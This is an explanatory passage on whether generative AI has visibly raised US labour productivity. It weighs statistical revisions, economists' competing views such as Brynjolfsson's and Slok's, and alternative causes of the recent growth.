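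Many factors other than AI could explain the rise in productivity since 2021. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the researcher Mark Ma writes that remote work, or job cuts in sectors such as technology, are more likely explanations. The data-centre boom also makes the productivity figures harder to interpret, because it adds expensive equipment to the nation's capital whether or not the customers get more done. Similarly, national productivity rose in the 1990s partly because chip makers became more efficient.

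Unremarkable growth of 2.1% in output per hour doesn't prove that AI has failed either. Growth might have slowed without it, and firms may still be paying for training and reorganisation. Some gains also fall outside the measure. Rogelberg reports that Stanford researchers used browsing data from 200,000 American households and found that generative AI made online chores, such as planning a trip or looking for a job, 76 to 176% more efficient. People spent the time they saved with friends or watching television, which adds nothing to output per hour.

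Revisions to national statistics are about as large as the AI effect economists are looking for. The first figures for late 2025 looked like a surge, but revisions soon removed part of it.

| Growth in US output per hour | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, annual rate | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, annual rate | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, compared with a year earlier | 2.8% | 2.5% |
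| 2025 as a whole | 2.2% | 2.1% |

An annual rate shows what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted all year, so it exaggerates short-term changes. The third-quarter figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and its release two months later. The trade paper Used Car News reprinted the fourth-quarter figures in *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and then in *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Revisions can also be upward. The bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because Americans had worked fewer hours than it had thought.

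### Whether a take-off has begun

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer support study and the J-curve paper, is the most prominent economist to argue that the gains are arriving. In the Financial Times in February 2026, he estimated that US productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025 and suggested that the country was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. He noted that the economy seemed to be growing at 3.7% in the fourth quarter, even though the government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 to 181,000. Mohamed El-Erian, a former chief executive of the investment firm Pimco, also sees output growing without jobs and compares this pattern to office automation in the 1990s.

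Later data weaken this argument. The official growth rate for 2025 is now 2.1%, not 2.7%, and business output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5% in the fourth quarter. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew no faster than it had in 2025, although companies were using far more AI.

Supporters can point to a longer run of good figures. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculates that output per hour grew by 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in a report that Rogelberg cites, found that productivity had grown by a total of 1.9% more than expected since ChatGPT's release, or about 0.6 points a year over three years. But the timing weakens the case for AI as the cause, because productivity sped up at the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and hardly any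 company had reorganised around it. Output per hour had also fallen in 2022, so part of the later growth was recovery.

Slok takes the opposite view from Brynjolfsson. Echoing Solow's remark about computers, he wrote that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He finds no sign of it in figures for employment, productivity or inflation, or in profit margins outside the seven largest technology companies. But he does not rule out a later surge, which he thinks will depend on how businesses use the technology.

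Ma thinks companies may be preventing the surge themselves. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor and found that firms whose staff wrote more favourably about AI were also more productive. He argues that cutting jobs in the name of AI makes the remaining workers resent the tools they are supposed to master. That is plausible, but low productivity could instead be causing the resentment, because people at a struggling company have more reason to fear for their jobs and to dislike new tools that management buys.

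The evidence so far favours Slok on whether a take-off is visible, but it doesn't settle whether one is coming. The American executives' forecast of a 2.3% gain over three years, or about 0.75 percentage points a year, gives economists a size to look for. Added to the present 2.1%, it would bring productivity growth to nearly 3% a year, slightly above the pace of the late 1990s. If growth stayed there until 2028, the increase would be too large for ordinary data revisions to account for, but economists would still have to show that AI caused it.
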